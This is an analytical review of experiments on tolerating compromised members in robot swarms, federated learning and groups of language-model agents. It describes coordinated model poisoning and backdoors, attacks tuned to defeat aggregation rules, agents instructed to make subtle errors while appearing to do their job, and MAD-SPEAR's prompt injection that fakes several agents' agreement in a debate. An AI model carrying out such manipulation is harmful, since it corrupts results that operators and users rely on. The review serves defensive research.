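In several experiments, robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate what share of it is white. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) simulated 20 robots on a floor that was 75% white. Up to seven of them always reported 0%. With plain averaging, one such robot typically shifted the others' estimate by more than ten percentage points. W-MSR, which drops extreme values from neighbours, coped with up to three such robots, but its error rose quickly with more.

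The third method in the comparison used a blockchain, a shared record that every robot copies and none can alter alone. A program on the blockchain averaged the robots' reports and rejected any that differed from the current average by more than 20 points. Each report required a deposit, which the robot lost if the program rejected the report. Seven liars, or 35% of the swarm, made little difference to the error when runs lasted a fixed time, but the average error was about 20 points when the swarm had to determine for itself that it had reached agreement.

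The deposit also made forged identities useless. Without it, a single robot that invented a new identity at every step defeated both plain averaging and W-MSR.

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) repeated the task with up to 24 real robots on a floor that was 25% white. With nine of the 24 robots (37.5%) always reporting 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, compared with 0.6 points when all were honest. Without the filter, the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of dishonest robots. The swarm took longer to settle with the filter because it had fewer valid reports to work with.

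These swarms could tolerate more than a third of their robots being compromised because those robots falsified only their reports about the floor. They did not attack the blockchain itself, so every robot averaged the same list of reports, and the relevant limit was one half.

The 2023 study also simulated compromised robots that lied at random, reporting either 0% or 100%, or any value in between. The errors were very similar to those from constant lies, perhaps partly because of the floor chosen. Its true value was 25%, which is 25 points from both the average random report of 50% and a constant report of 0%.

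Strobel and colleagues warned that smarter robots could get around their 2023 filter. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated such robots in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. The filter accepts reports within ten points of the current average, and every robot can read this rule. The smarter robots report nine points below the average, so the filter accepts their reports, and they report lower values as the average falls.

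If every honest robot reported exactly 25%, the program recalculated the average from the latest reports, and 30% of the robots lied this way, the estimate would fall only to about 21%. But real readings vary, and as the average falls, the filter excludes more of the high honest readings. Zakir and colleagues arranged the tiles in clusters, which makes the readings vary more, and the smart robots pushed the estimate towards zero.

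Their remedy is to let robots vote to expel one another. Each robot uses its own method, hidden from the others, to list suspects, and any robot named on at least half of the lists must leave. Newcomers may vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates.

In one test, compromised robots kept joining a healthy swarm of 12, and two more arrived each time the swarm expelled a robot. When newcomers had to contribute ten estimates before voting, compromised robots at one point made up 80% of the swarm, but their share fell below a third by the end. When one estimate was enough, the newcomers voted out the honest robots until only compromised robots remained. The swarm can thus survive a compromised majority as long as that majority cannot yet vote. It recovered partly because the test added no compromised robots during the last 15 minutes. The swarms also expelled some honest robots.

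Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Oracle*, tested coordinated attackers on 12 real robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark marked as valuable. Up to four attackers vouched for the wrong landmarks, refused to report, combined these two tactics, or blocked the other robots' view and shone blue lights to confuse their cameras. In ten trials of each tactic at each number of attackers, the swarm never accepted a wrong landmark. One or two attackers increased the decision time by less than half. With three or four, the decision took far longer, partly because they could form a wall in front of the landmark.

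A decision in this system requires two thirds of the swarm's reputation tokens, which determine the weight of each vote. When 12 robots hold equal shares, that means eight robots. Four attackers and one honest robot that misreads a colour can therefore outvote three others. In five of 400 longer simulations with four attackers, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. Pacheco and colleagues left these five runs out of their charts because they considered them beyond the system's intended limits. Yet they state that a swarm of 12 tolerates four faulty robots, although the classical formula allows only three.

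In the other runs, the attackers lost tokens each time the swarm reached a correct decision. After about five decisions, the average time to reach the next one had fallen from 6 minutes to 3.7.

### Small changes in federated learning

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can harm a shared model with small changes to their updates if they coordinate those changes. Designers of robust rules for training such models had assumed that an attacker had to send extreme updates to do harm.

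Each update is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters. The attackers first look at the honest updates from the computers they control and estimate the mean and standard deviation of each number. They all submit the same false list, in which every number is slightly off. A false number becomes the median if the attackers' computers and the honest computers whose numbers lie beyond it together form a majority. If the attackers control 24 of 50 computers, they need only two honest computers beyond the false number, and can shift each number by 1.75 standard deviations. By the same formula, the shift is 0.77 standard deviations with 15 compromised computers (30%) and 0.47 with ten.

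Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, can also select the false list. An honest update usually has a few numbers far from the mean, while every number in the false one is only moderately wrong, so the false one may be closer to the other updates. The attack also works against Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean and tolerates fewer compromised agents, up to about 25%.

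With 20% of computers compromised, the attack reduced the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. In another version, the attackers planted a backdoor, which makes the model give their chosen answer to certain inputs. Accuracy on other inputs did not drop, so the operator would have had no obvious sign of an attack.

These results don't contradict the proofs about robust rules. When 30% of agents are compromised, no rule can guarantee a worst-case error below 0.87 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.77 is smaller than that. An error of this size may do little harm in one round of training, but the attackers can push in a damaging direction every round.

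In later attacks, the attacker takes the rule into account. A sensitivity curve plots how far a rule's result moves as one input changes, so an attacker can use it to look for the input that moves the result most. *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2023) found that small changes chosen in this way can eventually stop many robust rules from reaching a useful model, even if the rules work in the short term.

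Attackers do not always need to coordinate. *XFED* (2026) tested malicious clients that did not collude, at shares from 1% to 30%. In one set-up, the server picked 1% of 10,000 clients at random in each round. One attack was very effective against plain averaging and also against robust rules and other defences.

*FedStrategist* (2025) identifies predictability as a weakness of fixed aggregation rules and proposes a defence that adapts its rule. In *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), separate pools of clients train competing models, and an evaluation selects among them. In its simplest test, the attacker compromises one pool. When compromised clients trained on deliberately wrong labels, the accuracy of plain averaging fell to about 46% on one dataset, while the competing pools gave more stable results. When the attacker tried to plant a backdoor, the evaluation often discarded the compromised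 pool's model.

This protection requires at least one good pool and an evaluation that the attacker cannot influence. One compromised pool is also hard to translate into a share of all clients. If 30% of clients were compromised and scattered at random, a pool of ten would have no compromised clients less than 3% of the time. The result with one bad pool is therefore weak evidence that the system tolerates 30% compromised clients.

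Results in this field depend heavily on the share of clients compromised, so a rule's success at 1% is poor evidence that it will work at 30%. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, robust rules held up with 1% of clients compromised, but the median failed with about 20% compromised in those by Mozaffari and colleagues.

### Random, constant and coordinated attackers

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results cannot be compared directly. The effect of the attackers' behaviour is easier to see in a single system. The table shows how often the earlier majority vote among ten agents reaches the correct verdict under each type of attack, if honest agents are right 80% of the time and half of the invoices are forged. Coordinated attackers always vote for the wrong verdict, as in the earlier calculation. Random attackers toss a coin, and constant attackers always vote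 to pay.

| Compromised agents among ten | Random | Constant | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| 3 | 87.8% | 78.6% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 63.0% | 26.2% |

Two coordinated attackers do more damage than four that vote at random. A system may therefore pass a test with 40% of its agents voting at random, as the factory network arguably did, but fail when 20% vote against the truth.

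Constant attackers fall in between because their votes are correct on genuine invoices. In the robot experiments, the floor did not change, so a robot that always reported 0% was wrong every time. Its reports were also far from the other robots' reports, which made them easy to filter out. This explains how a swarm could remain accurate with 37.5% of its robots lying constantly, while 20% of computers making small, coordinated changes could ruin an image classifier.

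A filter can therefore flatten the curve for one kind of attacker but leave it steep for another. The curve's shape also depends on what is measured. In the trials with 12 real robots, there were no wrong decisions with up to four attackers, but the time needed for a decision had already risen sharply at three.

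## Experiments with designs for language-model agents

Unlike voting servers and robots with light sensors, language-model agents can read another agent's answer, check the reasoning and decide whether to believe it. Several designs use this ability to tolerate compromised agents, and one reportedly produced correct results with six of seven agents compromised. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, such as maths problems, so that experimenters can mark the results.

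### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed a protocol called CP-WBFT, which gives more influence to agents that seem sure of their answers. It has three steps:

1. Every agent answers the question, and a probe gives the answer a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with those of its neighbours in the network. If a neighbour has a higher score, the agent adopts that neighbour's answer.
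3. The system averages the scores behind each remaining answer and returns the answer with the highest average. The number of agents supporting an answer matters only in a tie.

The paper tests two kinds of probe. The prompt-level probe prompts the agent to state its confidence. The hidden-level probe takes the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes, averages them over the whole answer, condenses them from about 4,096 values to 256, and feeds them to a simple classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. In separate tests, the classifiers correctly judged about 85% of maths answers.

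Zheng and colleagues tested the protocol on seven agents, one honest and six compromised. For the hidden-level probe, the honest agent ran a small version of Llama 3.1 and the compromised agents ran a small version of the older Llama 3. For the prompt-level probe, they ran GPT-4o-mini and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, respectively. Each test used ten questions on school maths, common sense, or safety, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. The safety questions test whether a model can recognize a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

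With the hidden-level probe, the system returned the correct result for all ten questions in every subject and every network layout. It did the same on maths and safety with 14 of 15 agents compromised. The prompt-level probe was less reliable. With six of seven agents compromised, the system using this probe returned the correct result for 90% to 100% of maths questions, 50% to 70% of common-sense questions and 20% to 40% of safety questions.

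The result could be correct even when most agents did not hold the correct answer. With the hidden-level probe, all seven agents ended up with it in a fully linked network, but only three did in a chain. In a star, where all agents communicate through a central one, only two did when the central agent was compromised. Each count equals the honest agent plus its direct neighbours. The result still counted as correct because the last step compares the scores of all seven agents, which works only if someone collects those scores honestly.

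### The claim to exceed one third

Zheng and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can often tolerate a larger share of compromised agents than the classical one-third limit allows. But that limit concerns agents that lie, whereas the compromised agents in these tests were weaker models trying to answer correctly. The published prompts describe them as helpful assistants and instruct them to solve the problem step by step. In the maths test with the prompt-level probe and a fully linked network, 70% of the seven agents' first answers were correct. The six compromised agents must therefore have been right at least 65% of the time, even if the honest agent was always right.

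In the tests with the hidden-level probe, one in seven of the first answers was correct. This implies that the honest agent was right on every question and the other six were always wrong, so the honest agent alone would have scored 100%, the same as the whole system. The protocol was useful for identifying the right answer among six wrong ones, but it did not improve on the honest agent's answers.

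The paper contrasts these results with "traditional" agents, which tolerated at most two or three compromised members out of seven, but the two groups faced very different opponents. The experimenters supplied the traditional agents' answers directly, and the compromised ones always gave wrong answers. In the matching maths tests, the compromised language-model agents were right more than half the time.

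The one-third limit also concerns agreement among agents, so it does not prevent an honest agent from recognizing a correct answer. If ten agents are looking for the factors of a large number, any honest agent can multiply the proposed factors and discard the wrong proposals, even if the other nine are lying. A good model can also check an answer in school maths by solving the problem again. But an agent cannot tell from the invoice whether the goods arrived.

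The prompt-level version of CP-WBFT can fail when far fewer than one third of the agents are compromised, if those agents lie. Suppose nine honest payment agents refuse to pay a forged invoice, with confidence between 0.80 and 0.95, and one compromised agent votes to pay it with confidence 1.00. In a fully linked group, all nine honest agents adopt the compromised agent's answer in the second step, so one compromised agent in ten is enough to break the protocol, just as it is for the mean.

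Lee and colleagues confirmed this weakness with one compromised agent in a group of seven. That agent sent irrelevant answers and always claimed full confidence. In a fully linked network, the accuracy of honest agents running GPT-5 fell from 85% to 17% on 30 common-sense questions. On competition maths problems, the accuracy of a smaller reasoning model fell from 78% to zero.

The hidden-level probe reads the numbers inside each agent's model instead of relying on what the agent claims about itself. An attacker who controls the computer that runs the model could supply false numbers, so the probe suits a company that runs all its agents on hardware it trusts. It would be much harder to use with agents from outside the company.

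The small size of the tests is another reason for caution. Ten correct results out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%. Because the questions were hand-picked, even that figure is hard to apply to other work.

### Letting the receiver judge

Lee and colleagues' own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores stated confidence and has each agent judge the answers it receives. It adapts W-MSR, the rule that drops extreme values from neighbours, to written answers:

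1. Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. Every agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. Each agent works through the problem independently and scores the answers it has received.
4. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that scored below its own.
5. It reads the remaining answers, with their scores, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.
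6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the experiments.

As in W-MSR, *F* is the maximum number of unreliable neighbours each agent may have, but here unreliable neighbours include honest agents that are often wrong as well as compromised ones. If no agent exceeds this limit, every answer that a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The agent would keep a lower-scoring answer only if it had discarded *F* others that scored no higher, and all of these answers would have come from unreliable neighbours, putting the agent over the limit.

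This guarantee applies only to scores, so the filter keeps a false answer if the agent scoring it rates it highly. Lee and colleagues identify the opposite risk, that an overconfident agent gives correct answers low scores, discards them and remains wrong.

SAC also gives a weaker guarantee of agreement than W-MSR. It requires the network to be only (*F* + 1)-robust, while W-MSR requires (2*F* + 1)-robustness. With (*F* + 1)-robustness, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others after filtering, but the honest agents may not settle on the same answer.

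Most of the experiments used four honest agents running a stronger model, two honest agents running a weaker one, and one compromised agent. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol used four honest agents and three compromised ones. The table covers fully linked networks and compares one agent running the stronger model alone with the majority of the honest agents after each protocol.

| Questions | Stronger model | Compromised | One strong agent alone | Honest majority after SAC | Honest majority after CP-WBFT |
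|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems (MATH, level 4) | GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 7 | 81% | 78% | 49% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 1 of 7 | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| 500 maths problems (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | 1 of 7 | 68% | 75% | 47% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 of 7 | 74% | 77% | 0% |
| Competition maths (HMMT-25) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 7 | 100% | 93% | 10% |

SAC resisted this attacker far better than CP-WBFT did. Its results ranged from about seven points worse than a single strong agent's to about seven points better, so its main benefit in these tests was to reduce the harm from not knowing which agents are honest. A user who picks one agent at random might pick a compromised one.

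Lee and colleagues also tested two compromised agents among seven, or 28.6%, on 30 of the level 4 maths problems. The honest majority was right on 83% to 90% of them after SAC, depending on the network, and on 40% to 43% after CP-WBFT. A strong agent alone was right on about 82%, assuming the compromised agents' irrelevant answers were never correct by chance. Each problem is 3.3 percentage points, so SAC's gain over one strong agent is between zero and about three problems.

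The attacker was also easy to detect. In every round, it sent an answer that the weaker model had given to a different question. An agent that solves the problem itself will usually give such an answer a low score. The experiments did not include a harder test, such as a plausible wrong answer with a convincing explanation.

More discussion did not always help. In the common-sense test, the accuracy of the strong GPT-5 agents fell from 83% or 84% to between 63% and 68% after one round, then recovered to between 78% and 83% by the sixth. Stopping after one round to save money would have left them less accurate than before the discussion.

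### Leaders, evaluators and blockchains

Some designs record the agents' answers and votes on a blockchain. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe two of them. In BlockAgents, the first has four steps:

1. Worker agents submit answers.
2. Evaluator agents assess the answers, and the first evaluator to assemble a valid record of its assessments becomes the leader.
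3. The other evaluators debate the leader's proposal over several rounds.
4. If a majority accepts the proposal, the system adds it to the blockchain. Otherwise, the process starts again with a new leader.

The second design, Trusted MultiLLMN, gives agents with a better reputation more voting weight. In each round, a different leader proposes an answer. The other agents compare it with their own and vote for it only if they think it is better. The answer passes if it gets more than two thirds of the voting weight.

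When votes are weighted, the compromised agents' share of the total weight matters more than their share of the agents. Suppose three of ten agents are compromised. If each has half the weight of an honest agent, they hold 18% of the total. If they have behaved well for months and each has twice the weight of an honest agent, they hold 46%. If an answer needs two-thirds of the weight to pass, they need only three honest votes to pass one in the second case, and the seven honest agents cannot pass one without the vote of at least one compromised agent.

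The blockchain helps an investigator find out later who supported a bad answer, but it does not check whether the answer was right.

Jo and Park criticize both designs for relying on a leader. If several compromised agents lead in succession, each failed attempt uses another round of slow and costly model calls. A poor answer can also win when better ones exist. In their example, seven agents produce answers of varying quality, and an agent with a mediocre answer leads. Three agents with worse answers vote for the leader's answer, which gives it a majority of four votes.

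Their own design, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

1. The user sends a question to all the workers, which answer it without consulting one another.
2. Each worker sends its answer to all the evaluators through a broadcast protocol that prevents it from giving different evaluators different answers.
3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.
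4. The evaluators exchange their scores through the same kind of broadcast protocol.
5. Each evaluator runs ordinary code that combines the scores for each answer with the geometric median. The answer with the highest combined score wins.
6. The user accepts the answer that a majority of evaluators return.

The design requires a synchronous network and an honest majority among both the workers and the evaluators. Limiting the total number of compromised agents is therefore not enough. In a system with ten workers and nine evaluators, an attacker needs only five of the evaluators, or 26% of all agents, to control the scores.

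In Jo and Park's accuracy test, DecentLLMs got 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions right, compared with 64 for a voting system that requires two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that requires a majority. But Jo and Park did not run the voting systems and instead assumed that the leader would always propose an answer ranked just high enough to pass. With nine workers, this is the fourth-best answer for the two-thirds system and the fifth-best for the majority system. A real leader would sometimes propose a better answer, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of DecentLLMs.

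The evaluators, which included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were also more capable than the workers, which ran small open models. The paper does not report how often one of these evaluators would have answered the questions correctly on its own, so it is unclear whether the elaborate procedure beats a single honest evaluator.

The test of hostile evaluators used one question, ten workers and eight honest evaluators. One worker was compromised, and its answer contained an advertisement and altered numbers. Jo and Park then added hostile evaluators one at a time. Each gave full marks to the compromised worker and zero to the nine others.

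A correct answer won with up to six hostile evaluators in a group of 14 (43%). When a seventh was added, the compromised worker won, although eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. The geometric median guarantees only that a hostile minority cannot push a result arbitrarily far, and when scores have a fixed maximum, a limited push can be enough to change the ranking.

When three of the 11 evaluators (27%) were hostile, the winning answer was still correct, but the compromised worker ranked above some honest workers, even though the honest evaluators had given its answer no more than 39 points out of 100. An attacker with a more plausible wrong answer would start from a higher score and probably need fewer hostile evaluators.

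Honest evaluators also made mistakes. With one hostile evaluator present, the best correct answer scored 88.2 and the best wrong answer scored 83.0. One honest evaluator, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, ranked that wrong answer first.

### Agreement by conversation

The designs described so far use fixed rules for at least part of the decision. Berdoz and colleagues tested agents that must reach agreement mostly by talking. In each round, every agent reads a summary of the previous round, proposes a number and explains its choice. After seeing all the proposals, each agent votes to stop or continue. The conversation ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

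With no compromised agents, all agents ended with the same valid number in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of 16.

In runs with no attacker present, warning the agents that some participants might be malicious made agreement harder. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and runs without the warning took about half as long.

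Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four compromised agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number. Even one compromised agent made the success rate collapse. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and the honest agents rarely stopped with an invalid result, so the compromised agents damaged liveness much more than safety.

The stopping rule helps to explain this. With three compromised agents, the group has 11 members and needs eight votes to stop. The compromised agents' instructions recommend voting to continue. If the compromised agents all do so, the conversation ends only when all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. The same is true with four compromised agents in a group of 12.

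Ordinary code could settle this task in one round. Each compromised agent in the experiment must send everyone the same message, so all honest agents receive the same list of numbers. With 12 agents, each could run a short program that sorts the list and returns the sixth number. All honest agents would then hold the same value, and with at most four compromised agents, it would lie within the range of the honest agents' starting numbers. The group would not stall, though the result would count as invalid under the experiment's rules if a compromised agent had proposed that number.

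When code counts the agents' answers, it cannot miscount, and another agent's arguments cannot change the total. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test of SAC, for example, all four honest agents had the right answer to every problem before the discussion began, and they outnumbered the three compromised ones. A plain count of the seven first answers would therefore have been right every time, but after six rounds of SAC the honest majority was right on 93% of the problems.

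A program can reliably count the agents' answers only if it can compare them and the attacker does not control it. If each agent does its own count, the agents need a broadcast protocol like the one DecentLLMs uses for its scores. The language models then only have to make judgments, and the guarantees of the classical proofs apply to the rest.

### Chains, flat groups and hierarchies

Many companies use language-model agents to divide a job instead of having them all answer the same question. For example, one agent may plan a program, another write it and a third test it. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of organizing such groups. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, all agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchy, several agents discuss the work and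 a higher-level agent uses what they produce.

The experimenters made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, using two methods. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. In the second, a program intercepted the agent's messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message. The other agents did not know that one of them was faulty. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, translating sentences and judging the quality of texts. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

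| Structure | Systems | Agents | Faulty share | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 5, 3 | 20%, 33% | 23.7% |
| Flat group | Camel, SPP | 2, 2 to 5 | 50%, 20% to 50% | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | 3, 4 | 33%, 25% | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent, which receives several versions of the same work and can compare them. In a chain, the tester receives only one program, and if it misses an error, no other agent will catch it.

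The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap. Errors reduced performance most in coding, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in maths and about 5% in the other two tasks. One of the two chains and one of the two flat groups did only coding, while both hierarchies did all four tasks. The share of faulty agents also varied between structures, but the flat groups had the highest shares and still did better than the chains.

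The faulty agent was never the one that produced the final result. In MAD, for instance, two agents debate and a third judges, and the faulty agent was always a debater. The small 5.5% drop was therefore measured with an honest judge. An attacker who compromised the judge instead of a debater would control the outcome with the same share of agents.

Without a faulty agent, the groups scored about five points higher than a single agent on a scale of 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues found that one faulty agent could cancel this advantage or make the group do worse than a single agent. For these tasks, a company that cannot rule out a faulty member might do just as well with one trusted agent.

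Instructing each agent to challenge the messages it received helped, as did adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. The inspector itself must also be secure, because an attacker who compromised it could alter every message it reviewed.

A few systems did better with errors than without. The largest gain was 12.1%, when MAD judged texts with GPT-3.5. Small changes in these scores may therefore not have much to do with security.

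*MAS-FIRE* (2026), a study that deliberately introduced faults into groups of language-model agents, also found that designs that let agents revisit their work did better. Designs with repeated loops of checking neutralized more than 40% of the faults that broke one-way workflows.

Both studies suggest that more capable models do not necessarily make a group of agents safer. According to *MAS-FIRE*, advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts because they followed instructions so strictly. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, rewriting an agent's instructions lowered performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o, which was better at making errors that the other agents did not notice.

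### Results near 30% and their cost

The next table gives each design's result from the test closest to 30% of agents compromised. The tests used different questions and measures, so the rows are not a ranking. The last column lists how many model calls must run one after another, a rough guide to delay.

| Design | Test nearest to 30% | Result | Model calls per question | Calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
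| CP-WBFT, stated confidence | 2 of 7 (28.6%), by Lee and colleagues | Honest majority right on 40% to 43% of 30 problems | 7 | 1 |
| CP-WBFT, hidden-level probe | None near 30%; lowest published share is 6 of 7 | – | 7 | 1 |
| SAC | 2 of 7 (28.6%) | Honest majority right on 83% to 90% of 30 problems | 91 | 13 |
| DecentLLMs | 3 of 11 evaluators (27.3%) | Right on the single question tested | About 21 | 2 |
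| BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN | None in Jo and Park's account | – | Depends on the number of rounds | Depends on the number of rounds |
| Agreement by conversation | 3 of 11 (27.3%) | Less successful than with no attackers; most failures were time-outs | Up to 1,100 | Up to 100 |
| Hierarchy | 1 of 3 or 1 of 4 | Average drop of 5.5% | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |
| Chain | 1 of 3 or 1 of 5 | Average drop of 23.7% | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |

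According to Lee and colleagues, SAC makes *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds. Ten payment agents running six rounds would make 130 calls for each invoice. The number of calls does not depend on how many neighbours each agent has, but each extra neighbour lengthens the prompts, which adds to the cost and the delay.

DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many agents were compromised. For comparison, Jo and Park simulated the two leader-based designs, assuming that all the compromised agents led in succession, and found that the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of compromised agents. A plain vote among ten agents takes ten calls, but the agents can work in parallel, so the vote takes no longer than the slowest agent.

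## Experiments with attackers who adapt or persuade

Most of the compromised agents in the experiments so far followed a fixed script, such as voting at random or sending an irrelevant answer. A real attacker can write a convincing answer, test it on a copy of the system and improve it before sending it. Language-model agents also tend to change their answers when others disagree with them, unlike a server that counts votes. The number of compromised agents may therefore not reliably predict how much damage they can do.

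### Two compromised agents among forty

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS, their rule for choosing the answer that most resembles its nearest neighbours, against an attacker who prepares in this way. In their system, a manager agent splits each task into subtasks and gives each one to one of four groups of ten agents. The ten agents answer separately, an aggregation rule turns their answers into one, and the manager combines the results into a final solution. Each agent ran one of six language models, chosen at random.

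The test used 500 tasks, 100 each in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. For each task, the experimenters picked one group at random and gave the attacker control of two of the group's ten agents. Those two are 5% of the 40 workers but 20% of their group. The 20% figure matters more because the aggregation rule combines the answers of only one group at a time.

SecMAS can tolerate at most four compromised agents in a group of ten, so it would be hard to claim that the whole system tolerates 30%. If 12 of the 40 workers were compromised at random, at least one group would contain five or more of them about 45% of the time. An attacker who could choose which agents to compromise would exceed the limit with only five in the same group, or 12.5% of the workers.

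The attacker could see everything the two agents it controlled saw and could make them send any answers. It prepared those answers with a copy of the target system. One language model drafted false answers, the copy combined them with honest ones, and a second model judged how well the false ones had worked and suggested improvements. After up to 15 rounds, the attacker sent the most successful pair. In some tests the attacker aimed for any wrong solution, and in others for a particular one.

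The experimenters also varied whether the attacker knew the aggregation rule, the language model behind the manager, and the honest agents' answers. An attacker that didn't know the rule practised against several rules in turn, and one that couldn't see the honest agents' answers used answers from similar agents instead.

When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against the earlier rules. The next table shows how the attacker's knowledge affected DecentLLMs, the design in which evaluators score every answer. The figures are averages across the five subjects when the attacker would accept any wrong solution.

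| What the attacker knew | Success against DecentLLMs |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 50% |
| The manager's model | 51% |
| The manager's model and the aggregation rule | 87% |
| All three | 92% |

Learning the rule helped the attacker a lot, while seeing the honest agents' answers added little. Keeping the rule secret still gave limited protection. An attacker that prepared against one rule and then faced another succeeded between 43% and 94% of the time, unless the second rule was SecMAS.

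With the same two agents compromised, four older attacks made DecentLLMs produce a wrong solution in only 5% to 15% of tasks in each subject. Three of them didn't use feedback to refine their answers, and the fourth did but ignored the aggregation rule. Someone who tested only these attacks would have concluded that DecentLLMs coped fairly well with 20% of a group compromised. The number of compromised agents stayed the same throughout, so the difference in results came entirely from how the attacker wrote its answers.

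The optimised attack almost always failed against SecMAS. Even an attacker with full knowledge, including a description of how SecMAS scores answers, caused a wrong solution in only five of the 500 tasks and never obtained the particular solution it wanted. When there was no attack, SecMAS's solutions were about as close to the correct ones as those of the five other rules.

Attacks on the rules became more successful as the number of compromised agents rose, although Wang and colleagues report that the success rate against SecMAS remained very low with three of ten agents compromised. When they kept the compromised share at 20% and varied group size from five to 20, larger groups did slightly better. Drawing the agents from more language models also helped.

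SecMAS also depends on the designer's estimate of *f*. With two agents compromised, the rule was vulnerable when *f* was set to one but resisted the attack when it was set to two, three or four. This is probably because, with *f* set to one, each answer is scored on its similarity to seven others. An honest answer has only seven other honest answers to compare with, so one odd answer among them lowers the scores of all the rest. With *f* set to two, each honest answer's score can leave out the oddest one.

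### What the test of SecMAS leaves out

With no attack, SecMAS and DecentLLMs both solved every task, as judged by a language model. Honest agents could therefore do these tasks reliably, as SecMAS requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SecMAS may be vulnerable to stronger attacks when the quality of honest answers varies a lot. A payment system would face that problem whenever an invoice was hard to judge.

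The attack also aimed for large errors, which a rule based on similarity is best at removing. If the attacker would accept any wrong solution, the judging model gave higher marks to drafts that moved the result further from the truth. If the attacker wanted a particular solution, the experimenters chose one that differed substantially from the correct one. The experiment did not test small errors, such as a single altered digit in an account number.

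GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and their reference solutions, drafted and judged the attacker's answers, and decided whether each attack had succeeded. It was also one of the six models the agents ran on. Claude Opus 5 checked the reference solutions, but no human checked the judgments behind the success rates. Any blind spot in GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore affect several parts of the experiment. This is unlikely to explain the gap between 92% and 1%, but it makes the exact figures less certain.

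The attacker could change only what its own agents said, so the experiment did not test whether false inputs, such as forged invoices, could deceive the honest agents.

### One message that imitates several agents

The agents in a SecMAS group never read one another's answers, whereas in a debate each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and answers again, for several rounds. In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) attacked such a debate by compromising a single agent.

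The attack uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or a CV. The compromised agent ignores the other agents and gives a wrong answer with plausible reasoning. Its message also includes fake messages from other agents, which all appear to have reached the same answer independently and with great confidence. This is a kind of Sybil attack in which the additional agents exist only in the text of one message.

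In the main tests, one of four agents was compromised and the debate lasted three rounds. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27% on one set of maths problems and from 87% to 47% on questions about logical fallacies. Judging by the percentages, each set probably contained only 15 or 30 questions, so the figures are imprecise, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

An older attack, which tries to trap an agent in a loop, did far less harm with the same number of compromised agents. On two sets of maths problems, the debate gave a wrong answer 7% of the time under the older attack and 57% under the new one. The new attack also tripled the amount of text agents wrote, because honest agents kept rechecking their work when they saw many confident answers that disagreed with theirs.

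Cui and Du then used six agents instead of four, which reduced the compromised share from one quarter to one sixth. The attack was no weaker, although this change would have increased the margin of safety in a classical protocol.

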